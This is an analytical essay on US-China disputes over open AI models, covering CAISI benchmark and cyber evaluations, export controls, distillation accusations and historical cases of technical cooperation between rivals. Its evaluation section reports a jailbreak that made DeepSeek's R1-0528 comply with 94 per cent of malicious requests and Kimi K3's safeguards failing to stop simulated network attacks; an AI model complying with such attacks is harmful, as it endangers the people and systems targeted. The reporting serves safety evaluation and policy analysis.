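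Officials who want American open models to spread could hardly argue that openness itself is dangerous, so the debate shifted to whose models Americans should use. In August 2026 the Little Tech Association, a group of nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies, wrote to the White House and Lutnick asking them not to restrict access to Chinese open models. Days later, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta sent letters opposing early regulation of open models, as Science and Technology Daily's *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide* (2026) reports approvingly. These companies have their own interests, since start-ups want cheap models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. But the letters are also evidence that Chinese models have become useful enough for American companies to defend. By mid-October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026),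 Washington had chosen narrower measures such as procurement bans.

### What American testers found

CAISI has tested a series of Chinese models since September 2025. Its first report, which Longterm Wiki summarises, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that the American models did better on most. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

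| Model and date of test | Overall ability | Cyber ability |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Best Chinese model so far, behind leading American ones | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Similar to GPT-5, about 8 months older | 32% of hacking puzzles, against 71% for GPT-5.5 |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, 6 months older | Similar to Opus 4.6, 4 months older |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Not tested | Better than GLM-5.2, well behind the best American models |

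CAISI combines many benchmarks into one score with a method from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), or one half when ability equals difficulty. On CAISI's reported scale, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro about 800 points and GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

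DeepSeek's report on V4 Pro put it level with American models only two months old. Its account differs from CAISI's mainly because of the choice of tests. On public mathematics benchmarks, V4 Pro scored between 96 and 97 per cent, close to GPT-5.5. On two benchmarks with private questions, it fell far behind, scoring 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on a programming test and 46 to 79 on abstract puzzles. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

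A Chinese reader still has reason to be suspicious. CAISI has a mandate to secure American dominance in standards, and the programming test is its own, which outsiders cannot see or repeat. Its comparison of safeguards was also uneven, because it ran the GLM-5.2 weights alone but left the filters on for the American models. That comparison is fair for someone deciding what to download but less fair to Zhipu's online service, and CAISI acknowledges that tests of the service might give different results.

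CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models. V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and no publicly known attack hijacked GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent. An office that only wanted to warn customers away from Chinese models would probably have left these results out.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They asked it to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. In 41 tests of exploit writing, K3 never gained full control of a target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.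 The simulated network had no active defenders, so the agencies concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems. Moonshot then released the model's weights.

### Beijing's second thoughts

Chinese officials present their companies' open models as a gift to the world. In November 2025 Xi said that AI should become a public good for the international community, and in July 2026 he told the Shanghai conference that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Webster warns against reading too much into that phrase, which goes back to the 2017 plan, before today's language models existed. Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing could stop open releases at any time but has so far found the risk acceptable. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change that, but he doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the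 government already watches the domestic internet closely.

Chinese officials had already talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos had also alarmed them.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Under the draft, companies could not export technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and would need a licence to export technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

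The draft is much gentler on openness than the headlines suggested. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that companies would get automatic licences to publish AI technology as open source, and that the rules wouldn't cover anything already public. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and websites. Companies would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, with easier terms if they run the servers themselves. Members of WAICO, the organisation China founded in Shanghai, would get extra help with exports for training, shared technology and joint rules. On 22 October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas (ChinaTechNews, *China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). It added that AI companies could continue commercialisation "as usual"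 (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

Still, a government that requires a licence for what it gives away can also refuse to grant one. The draft weakens Beijing's complaint that other countries overstretch national security, because Beijing's own spokesperson justified the controls on national security grounds. The help for WAICO members also makes access depend partly on diplomatic ties. The fear of AI-written malware is reasonable, though, and Washington shares it.

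DeepSeek's December policy is a similar compromise. Approval to offer a model online will no longer count as approval to publish its weights. Before deciding whether to publish the weights, DeepSeek will compare the model with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed ones.

### Learning or theft

The most bitter dispute about openness is over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical records, but it did not publish those records, so outsiders have to trust its attribution.

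In October Anthropic reported further industrial-scale attempts to extract Claude's reasoning traces, the working it produces before an answer. According to Zhou, the company responded by preventing users from editing earlier parts of a conversation. Some people in Washington wanted to put the Chinese companies on the Entity List, the trade blacklist, but by mid-October the government had not done so.

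The American companies call this theft because they spent billions of dollars developing abilities that a competitor can copy by paying only for a model's answers. Their terms forbid customers to use outputs to build rival models, and people who open thousands of false accounts to do so presumably know that. The companies also object on safety grounds, because a copy can acquire dangerous skills without the original's safeguards.

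But distillation itself is common practice. American companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. When DeepSeek released R1, it allowed others to distil it, and it had already distilled R1 into smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. During the peer review of its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that its web data contained text written by OpenAI's models. People who side with the Chinese companies also note that American developers trained on books and articles without asking, and that OpenAI asked the White House to protect its freedom to do so.

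The comparison with books is a fair criticism of OpenAI's tone, but it doesn't excuse fake accounts. The dispute would be easier to settle if both sides separated how a developer gets a model's outputs from what it does with them. Fraud is against both countries' rules, but governments could reasonably disagree about whether a company may own everything its model writes. Beijing may come to sympathise with the American position, since its July talks with companies also covered tougher penalties for stealing Chinese AI technology.

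The Decoder suggests distillation as one reason K3 is weak at writing exploits. This is plausible, because a developer can copy only the skills that appear in the original model's answers, and American companies block many requests for help with attacks. If so, filters on closed American models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open Chinese ones.

### Easier to test, harder to limit

Open weights let testers in Washington and Beijing examine identical copies of a model and compare results without revealing secrets or relying on the developer's cooperation, which is useful when the two governments distrust each other. By contrast, the agencies tested K3 before Moonshot published the weights, and they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

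At present, this advantage mostly helps the Americans. The best Chinese models are open, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed and don't officially offer them in mainland China. A Chinese lab that finds a flaw in a closed model cannot be sure the company will still be running the same version a week later.

Limits on publishing models are much harder to make work. If the two governments agreed that nobody should publish a model above some level of cyber ability, neither could break the agreement secretly, because others would see the release. But neither could undo a breach, and a single release by a company in a third country could make the agreement pointless. Checks would therefore have to come before publication and cover every developer able to reach the threshold, and those developers are now in more than two countries.

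DeepSeek's method of comparing each model with what is already available can also let the acceptable level of danger rise. If every company may publish whatever adds little to the existing danger, each stronger model raises the level against which the next is judged, even though no company ever decided that the new level was safe. A fixed threshold would prevent this, but a company that was the only one to keep to it would lose users to the others.

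A waiting period looks easier to agree on than a ban. Zhipu has already accepted a two-week delay, and MiniMax has withheld some of its M4 model's abilities. During a longer delay, testers could report the software flaws a model finds to the companies that maintain the software, including those in the other country. The ministry spokesperson who announced the October draft also proposed that countries work together on the proliferation of AI technology and loss of control. American officials use a word similar to "proliferation" for their own fears about open weights.

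## How framing affected earlier technical cooperation between rivals

Rival governments have shared safety technology before, even for nuclear weapons. Some of these arrangements lasted for decades and others fell apart within months. They are the best evidence on whether officials' words affect cooperation, but they are hard to interpret because governments tend to speak more kindly of a rival when relations are already improving. The most useful cases are those where officials' tone did not match the direction of relations.

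### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating unless someone with authority supplies the code. President John F. Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech that Soviet officials could read. American scientists also raised it with Soviet colleagues in private.

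American officials talked about accidents and unauthorised use, which both governments had reason to fear, and could do so while treating the Soviet Union as an enemy. Soviet officials said almost nothing in public about how they guarded their own weapons. Accounts differ on how much the Americans shared. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) says that the United States shared "basic designs". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who wrote the main study of these cases, concludes that it shared only the general concept.

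Self-interest is enough to explain the disclosure. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have killed millions of Americans, and describing a weapon's lock revealed little about the weapon itself. The cooperation never broke down, because there was no programme to cancel.

China asked for the same technology twenty years later. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's test site as a private citizen, and his hosts asked for help with permissive action links (PALs). The Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). That reason looks weak, because the treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, and China had tested its first bomb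 in 1964, early enough to count as a nuclear state under the treaty's definition.

Washington was on much better terms with Beijing in 1982 than it had been with Moscow in 1962, and was cooperating with China against the Soviet Union. The Chinese request still failed, which suggests that friendly language was not enough. The outcomes probably differed because China asked for help with a working device. By then American engineers were building the locks deep into the weapon, so explaining how they worked could have revealed a good deal about the warhead.

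### The laboratory exchange

In the 1990s the two countries tried a more ambitious form of cooperation. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, had seen the security of Russian nuclear materials deteriorate after the Soviet collapse and wanted to know whether China had similar problems. On his first visit, in March 1994, he found safety and security practices at a civilian nuclear institute near Beijing lax or non-existent. In July the State Department authorised scientists from three American weapons laboratories to work with their Chinese counterparts, at first only on arms control and nonproliferation.

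*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998), written by the project's manager at Sandia National Laboratories, lists the objectives the two sides wrote together: to contribute technology to arms control, to build "mutual trust" while protecting each country's secrets, and to form lasting professional relationships. Both sides called the exchange unofficial, though officials from six American agencies supervised it. Each country paid its own costs, unlike in the American programme with Russia. The Chinese physicist Yang Fujia, who had arranged many of the early contacts, advised Hecker that there should be "no mixing" of scientific and official contacts. A scientist could deal directly with the weapons laboratory, but an official had to go through the military's science commission.

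The main project was a 1998 demonstration near Beijing of ways to protect and track nuclear material. China provided the building, the material and the measuring instruments, and the United States provided sensors, an alarm and entry-control computer, and accounting software. In August 1997, American scientists had held a workshop on how they help their government control nuclear exports. Eighteen Chinese weapons scientists attended, in the same week that Beijing issued new export rules. One representative of their academy concluded that "the government has to listen to us".

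Technology and secrecy limited cooperation in ways that no change of framing could have fixed. The Americans proposed analysing earthquake-like signals from mining explosions in both countries, which would help monitors tell mining from nuclear tests. China's test-site institute declined because the data might have helped outsiders calculate the power of past Chinese tests. Hecker's hosts had listed lasers, shock waves and computational physics among their interests, but the State Department limited cooperation to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Hecker thinks the close ties between weapons scientists were already weakening by then, well before the programme ended.

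### The Cox Report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under the Republican Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. The committee soon widened its inquiry to nuclear espionage. In a report released in May 1999, it charged that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads and that China collected secrets partly through contacts with American laboratory scientists.

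China's State Council Information Office called the Cox committee's theft charge a "groundless, vicious slander" in *Sensational Lies* (1999), part of a longer reply titled *Facts Speak Louder Than Words and Lies Will Collapse by Themselves* (1999). The full reply accused the committee of distorting "normal" scientific exchanges to stir up feeling against China. The Livermore laboratory also objected in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), which describes "elaborate controls" on the exchange from the beginning and blames the Cox allegations for its suspension.

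The people who made the visits saw them as a way to build trust, while the committee saw them as spying. The programme ended around the time the framing changed. American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact, and the Chinese government stopped dealing with the American laboratories for several years.

A panel of outside experts under Admiral David Jeremiah found that espionage had given China at least basic design information on several modern American warheads and had probably sped up its weapons programme. The panel thought China was more likely to use the information to improve its own designs than to copy American ones. The Cox committee was less sure of the damage than its headlines implied. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999), the committee wrote that assessing how much the losses had helped China was complicated "because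 so much is unknown".

There is little sign that the exchange caused the leak. The Chinese document that alarmed American intelligence reached the Central Intelligence Agency in 1995, before joint projects started in 1997. Chinese scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since the 1970s, so earlier contacts are harder to rule out as a source, but Hecker writes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage there. The Jeremiah panel asked the government to weigh the value of scientific contacts before abandoning them.

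The exchange would probably have stopped for a while even without the Cox Report. Republicans wanted to blame President Bill Clinton for being soft on China. Prosecutors held Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, in solitary confinement before he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, and Beijing suspended arms control talks in response. The accusation of theft may do more to explain why the exchange never properly restarted than why it stopped.

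### Two conditions in a letter

By late 2003 relations had recovered and both sides wanted to resume cooperation. Hu Side, a former head of China's nuclear weapons academy, told Hecker in January 2004 that he favoured this. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, had already written that the United States was willing. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, replied that a letter must also state that the past cooperation had been "legal" and "mutually beneficial".

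Brooks could get the Bush administration to agree that the exchanges had been legal, but not that they had been beneficial, because officials still believed the Cox Report's insinuations. After several attempts in 2005 and 2006, he told Hecker that the Chinese would just have to get over it. The Obama administration did not send a letter calling the exchanges legal and beneficial either, although Obama, as a candidate, had supported resuming them.

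Hu explained that the general would not give way because Chinese media had spread the Cox accusations widely and much of the public believed them. People suspected that scientists who had been national heroes had merely copied the Americans, and some of the scientists felt that even family and friends thought so. Beijing held a gala to honour them with medals. The American accusations of theft had hurt the reputations of scientists whose agreement the Americans later needed.

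Of these cases, this one gives the strongest evidence that framing can block cooperation, since both sides had a programme in mind and disagreed over two phrases describing the past. But Qian may have wanted the letter as protection as well as an apology, since a signed American statement would have helped him if another committee accused his scientists of spying. China also needed the Americans less than it seemed to. Its weapons institutes had worked with Russia's since 1992, on subjects closer to weapons science than anything Washington would discuss. Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear materials and related tasks, so the part of the exchange the Americans cared about most was minor for their partners.

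Cooperation continued under other names, mostly with Chinese civilian institutes, and Chinese participants were told not to use the term "lab-to-lab". The two countries improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material before the 2008 Olympics, and in 2016 they opened a joint training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Official engagement on nuclear security has since broken down, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit. In July, NTI helped host an unofficial meeting of experts at the training centre. Pan's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy* argues more broadly that steady scientific diplomacy benefited both countries, and questions the now common description of nuclear energy as a race.

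### Ding's explanation

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Ding asks why the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with its rivals in only some cases. He argues that it depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. As Hatz (2025) summarises the reasoning in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, sharing a simple technology only requires passing on the idea. Sharing a complex one requires close technical cooperation, which could expose both sides' sensitive information, so neither will go ahead without a high degree of trust.

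The explanation fits the nuclear cases well. A speech could convey the idea of a warhead lock to Moscow despite deep hostility, but building a modern lock into a Chinese warhead would have required engineers from both sides to discuss how the warhead worked. Protecting nuclear material is also complicated, since sensors, software, measurements and guards have to work together. The demonstration near Beijing came after more than a decade of visits. Cooperation went much further in Russia, where the two sides met as peers and Washington worried about poorly secured nuclear material.

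Ding's account can predict whether an exchange would work without considering what officials called it, and the technology seems to explain the PAL cases better than the language does. But the Cox Report probably affected trust. Hecker and Hu still trusted each other enough to plan new projects in 2004, but their governments could not agree. If trust between governments depends partly on what the press and legislators say about earlier contacts, framing can matter even if Ding is right. The 1999 case can't show how much framing mattered, because the accusations arrived together with evidence of real espionage.

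### Where the nuclear analogy fails

The PAL story appeals to people who want the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that the United States may again find it in its own interest to keep a competitor safer, and that earlier contact between experts makes later cooperation easier. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and argues that the comparison can help even when the two technologies differ, because it is also useful to learn which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Three differences are especially important for safety cooperation.

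Governments owned the nuclear weapons and the laboratories that designed their locks, so Kennedy's officials could decide by themselves what to disclose. Private companies build the leading AI models. Before an American official can promise to share a safety method that belongs to Anthropic or OpenAI, the official must persuade or compel the company, which will consider its competitors at home as well as those in China. Companies and universities can also share a great deal without asking the government. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries, and that China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017.

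Software is also much easier to copy than a lock. Soviet engineers who heard about PALs still had to design and build their own. An AI safety tool may be a program that works as soon as someone downloads it, and its makers could not recall it, just as they could not recall open weights. Easy copying makes promises harder to check too, since a foreign inspector can count warheads more easily than copies of a file.

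The hardest difference to deal with is that knowledge about AI safety can make AI more capable, whereas a PAL does not make a bomb more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers like the preferred ones. This made models better behaved and also much more useful. Tests for dangerous abilities raise a related problem, because a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain information about building one. Joint work could also let one side hide a backdoor in shared software.

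Safety work was not completely separate from weapons development in the nuclear case either. In October 1994 Hecker's Chinese hosts told him that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. China conducted one that week without telling him. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher, has since written that this test demonstrated principles for a more advanced generation of warheads. China did test a safer type of explosive in July 1996, so the safety explanation was partly true. Hecker also believes that Chinese scientists were less interested in particular designs than in how American laboratories organise research. That knowledge is useful for every purpose and almost impossible to avoid discussing on a friendly visit.

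RAND suggests that Washington might do better to avoid technical matters with China and work on risk management procedures or incident reporting. Bucknall and colleagues favour shared protocols and research on ways to verify that others are keeping an agreement. Both recommendations fit Ding's explanation, since two governments can discuss these subjects without much trust. The same is true of the incident channel agreed in September.

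### Apollo-Soyuz and the Wolf Amendment

Cooperation in space involved civilian agencies and contractors, and it raised the same worry about helping a rival catch up. In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed to develop a common docking system for their spacecraft. They justified it mainly on safety grounds, because a craft that could dock with the other side's could rescue its crew. Both countries knew the danger, since an explosion had nearly killed the crew of Apollo 13 in 1970 and three Soviet cosmonauts had died on Soyuz 11 in 1971. Officials also described the joint flight as a symbol of better relations, and the crews' handshake in orbit on 17 July 1975 gave them an image of that.

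The project involved technical exchange as well as a symbolic handshake. The engineers designed a docking mechanism together and added an airlock, because Apollo carried pure oxygen at low pressure while Soyuz carried ordinary air. Soviet engineers explained to the Americans what had gone wrong on Soyuz 11, though their government disliked publicising failures. Some American critics said the project gave technology away. But each side could build its half of the connector without revealing the design of the rest of its spacecraft, which is why the project fits Ding's explanation.

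Framing the partnership around safety did not protect it when relations worsened. Plans for a joint flight of the American Space Shuttle and a Soviet space station were never carried out, and President Ronald Reagan let the space agreement expire in 1982 in response to martial law in Poland. After the Cold War, the Shuttle docked with the Russian station Mir using a later version of the same docking mechanism.

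In 2011 Congress passed a measure by Representative Frank Wolf that bars NASA from spending money on bilateral work with the Chinese government or Chinese companies without specific permission, and it has renewed the ban since. Wolf cited espionage, human rights and the Chinese military's control of the space programme. Chinese officials describe their programme as peaceful and open to all countries, and have offered places on their space station through the UN.

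Relative strength explains the different American treatment of the Soviet and Chinese space programmes better than military control does, since the Soviet programme was thoroughly military too. The Soviet Union had put the first person in orbit and was a partner of similar standing to NASA, whereas American legislators in 2011 saw China mainly as a country that would learn from the United States. The Cox Report probably mattered as well, since the committee had started by investigating satellites, and two American companies later paid fines of $14 million and $32 million over technology that had reached China. It may matter just as much that a president decided on cooperation with the Soviet Union and Congress decided on cooperation with China, because presidents can use cooperation to improve relations with a rival, while members of Congress gain little from it.

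Even under the ban, the two agencies exchanged data in early 2021 on the orbits of their spacecraft around Mars to reduce the risk of a collision. This was a narrow safety problem, and both sides could see the value of solving it without calling each other partners. The ban was written in terms of espionage and human rights, but it still allowed cooperation to prevent accidents if NASA met the legal conditions.

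### Commercial theft in cyberspace

The 2015 understanding on hacking is closer to AI in another way, because it concerned software and the interests of private companies. American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers stole trade secrets. They distinguished this from spying for national security, which they considered normal and did themselves. Beijing denied the thefts, called China a victim of hacking, and had little reason to accept a distinction that made American spying acceptable but not its own.

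On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of intellectual property to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also set up a hotline and regular talks on cybercrime. The wording favoured the American distinction between commercial theft and spying for national security, but it applied equally to both countries and contained no accusation of past theft, so Xi could accept it without admitting anything.

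US pressure explains most of the timing of the 2015 cyber agreement. The US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, after which Beijing suspended a working group on cyber issues. In August 2015, weeks before Xi's state visit, newspapers reported that the White House was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. Xi wanted a successful visit, and an agreement was the easiest way to avoid the sanctions.

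Whether the understanding worked is disputed. The security company FireEye found in 2016 that intrusions by groups it traced to China had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding. The decline may have come from the charges against the officers, or from Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and campaign against corruption, which would have made freelance hacking by soldiers riskier. By 2018 American officials said that China was breaking its promise, and that December prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long campaign of commercial hacking on behalf of the Ministry of State Security. By then the United States had started a trade war, so Beijing had less to lose by being caught.

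The two governments never agreed on how to verify the promise. Each relied on its own investigators and had little reason to accept the other's findings. Because the promise defined narrowly what was forbidden, either side could say when it had been broken, which a general promise of responsible behaviour would not have allowed, but the narrow definition could not ensure compliance.

### The science agreement

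The oldest technical cooperation arrangement between the two governments is the science and technology agreement that Deng Xiaoping and President Jimmy Carter signed on 31 January 1979, weeks after the countries established full diplomatic relations. It has survived by being scaled back. The agreement promised cooperation on the basis of equality, reciprocity and mutual benefit. Deng saw American science as critical to modernising China, while Carter's officials saw China as a partner against the Soviet Union. According to Hecker, scientific exchanges tripled that year.

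The agreement provided little funding, but it gave government agencies a legal framework for working together. One of its best results came in the 1990s, when American and Chinese researchers followed about 250,000 women in China and showed that taking folic acid around the time of conception greatly reduced serious brain and spine defects in their babies. The finding benefited children everywhere, and it is hard to see how either government could have used it against the other.

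For decades, the United States and China renewed their science and technology agreement roughly every five years without much argument. When it came up for renewal in 2023, Republican members of the House asked the State Department to let it lapse, arguing that Beijing would use joint research for its military. The Biden administration extended it twice for six months, let it expire in August 2024 and signed a new version on 13 December, a few weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. The new agreement runs for five years and covers only basic research between government agencies. It has stronger rules on sharing data and on the safety of researchers, and it excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI.

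American officials presented the 2024 version of the 1979 agreement as a modernised one with guardrails, while Chinese officials continued to speak of mutual benefit. Circumstances had also changed, because China was poor and useful to the United States against the Soviet Union in 1979, but by 2024 it was a scientific equal and the main rival of the United States. Even if officials had kept the language of 1979, someone would have wanted to exclude AI. Calling the remaining cooperation "basic research" made it easier to defend against the charge that it helped the Chinese military, and probably saved the work on subjects such as influenza and air quality.

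### What the words added

| Case | Main frame | Best explanation without framing | What framing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PALs and the Soviet Union, 1960s | Accidents that threaten both sides | The idea was simple, and both sides would be safer | Little; it let officials justify helping an enemy |
| PALs and China, 1982 | Nonproliferation | China wanted a complex device, not just an idea | Little |
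| Laboratory exchange, 1994–99 | Trust, then theft | Real espionage, party politics and the embassy bombing | Some in ending it, much in preventing a restart |
| Apollo-Soyuz, 1975 | Rescue and détente | Equal partners and a connector that revealed little | Some public support, but no protection later |
| Wolf Amendment, 2011 | Espionage and human rights | China was behind, and Congress decided | Helped to make the ban last |
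| Cyber understanding, 2015 | Commercial theft, with no blame | The threat of sanctions | Let Beijing agree without admitting anything |
| Science agreement, 1979 and 2024 | Mutual benefit, then basic research | A common enemy, then a rivalry | Helped a smaller version to survive |

In these cases, governments cooperated when each expected to gain and could limit what it revealed. Even a well-chosen frame did not produce cooperation when interests and technology were against it. Framing had smaller effects, such as on which subjects stayed on the list, and it mattered most after a breakdown. The laboratory exchange is the best example, though it is a single case and most of the account comes from Hecker, who helped build the programme and thinks it should have continued.

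The cases also suggest that wording matters more when it requires one side to concede something about the past. Obama and Xi agreed on a rule about future hacking even though they disagreed about who had hacked whom. Qian wanted Washington to say that the old exchange had benefited both countries, but no American official would contradict the Cox Report in writing. A statement about the future would have been easier to obtain, but it would not have repaired the Chinese scientists' reputations.

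Seven cases are too few to support a general law, particularly when they were chosen after their outcomes were known. Also, officials may never have proposed some projects because the prevailing framing made them unthinkable, and such projects would leave few records. If so, the table understates the effect of framing.

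## What the two governments have agreed on AI since 2023, and in what words

The United States and China have both accepted several statements on AI since late 2023. Some are declarations that dozens of countries signed. Others exist only as readouts, the accounts that each government publishes after a meeting. Officials can omit from a readout anything they regret or never quite agreed to. Diplomats probably negotiated any sentence that appears in both readouts, but a claim that appears in only one needs checking.

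### Bletchley, 2023

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Chinese officials would call both kinds of harm matters of *anquan*, so Washington and Beijing could accept the warning without settling which kind they feared more. The declaration also included a passage on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, told the summit that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI, as Xi's Initiative had said two weeks earlier.

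The practical work went ahead largely without China. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, including the United States but not China, agreed with leading companies on safety tests for new models. China nominated an expert to the panel advising the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of the summit, but it did not sign the ministers' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024.

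### Geneva, 2024

Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their officials would talk about AI. The White House wrote that the talks would address the risks of advanced AI and improve safety. The Chinese account listed a government dialogue on AI among the meeting's results but did not mention the dialogue's purpose.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and the two governments gave different accounts of them. American officials said they had stressed "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, a phrase from Biden's executive order, and had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. Chinese officials said they had objected sternly to American restrictions and had supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI. The two sides agreed only on the general idea that AI brings opportunities as well as risks. They published no joint statement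 and set no date for another meeting.

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the second round never reached the agenda because the U.S. administration changed in early 2025. That is only part of the explanation, because Biden's officials did not hold another round in the eight months they had after Geneva.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

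On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. A Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building followed on 1 July, with American support. Both passed by consensus.

Each government put its preferred phrase in the title of its own resolution and then supported the other's. The American title mentions sustainable development, which made the resolution easier for Beijing to support. The Chinese resolution includes a call for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, which Beijing can cite against export controls. Washington could accept this because General Assembly resolutions on such subjects are not binding. Both resolutions cover only non-military AI, so neither government had to discuss the uses that worry the other most.

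China then formed a group of countries at the UN to promote capacity-building. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue on AI governance. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2. The United States voted against, although it had supported the UN's language on AI.

### One sentence about nuclear weapons

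At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments' accounts included this statement and another about developing military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear statement is the closest match in wording between any two readouts on AI.

American officials had wanted such a statement for some time. The United States had adopted a similar policy in its 2022 nuclear review, and Britain and France had made comparable commitments. In September 2024, China had declined to endorse a broader document on military AI that about 60 countries endorsed at a conference in Seoul, so its agreement in Lima was a real change.

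Both governments also gave up little by agreeing to the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. No leader gains much by letting a machine decide to start a nuclear war, and China keeps its weapons under tight central control. The wording does not restrict the use of AI in warning systems. If a system falsely detected incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, the launch would still comply with the wording because a human had made the decision.

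The AI dialogue stopped after the Lima statement, although Fudan University notes that observers had taken the statement as a sign that the dialogue might extend to strategic weapons. The two governments have not announced any talks on how to carry out or verify the promise they made in Lima. In February 2026, neither endorsed the closing statement of a military AI conference in Spain.

### Paris, then Delhi

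About 60 countries, including China but not the United States, signed the closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025. They called for AI that was open, inclusive, ethical and safe, and for a narrower gap between rich and poor countries, among other things. Most of this was already in texts that Beijing liked. Vance's speech at the summit explains the American refusal reasonably well, since he argued against regulation and the statement favoured more international governance. Britain also refused, saying the text did too little on national security.

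A year later both the United States and China endorsed the declaration of the next summit, in Delhi, which called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. The American delegation still rejected global governance, but the commitments were voluntary and general enough that it could endorse them without dropping that objection.

### Institutes that could not meet

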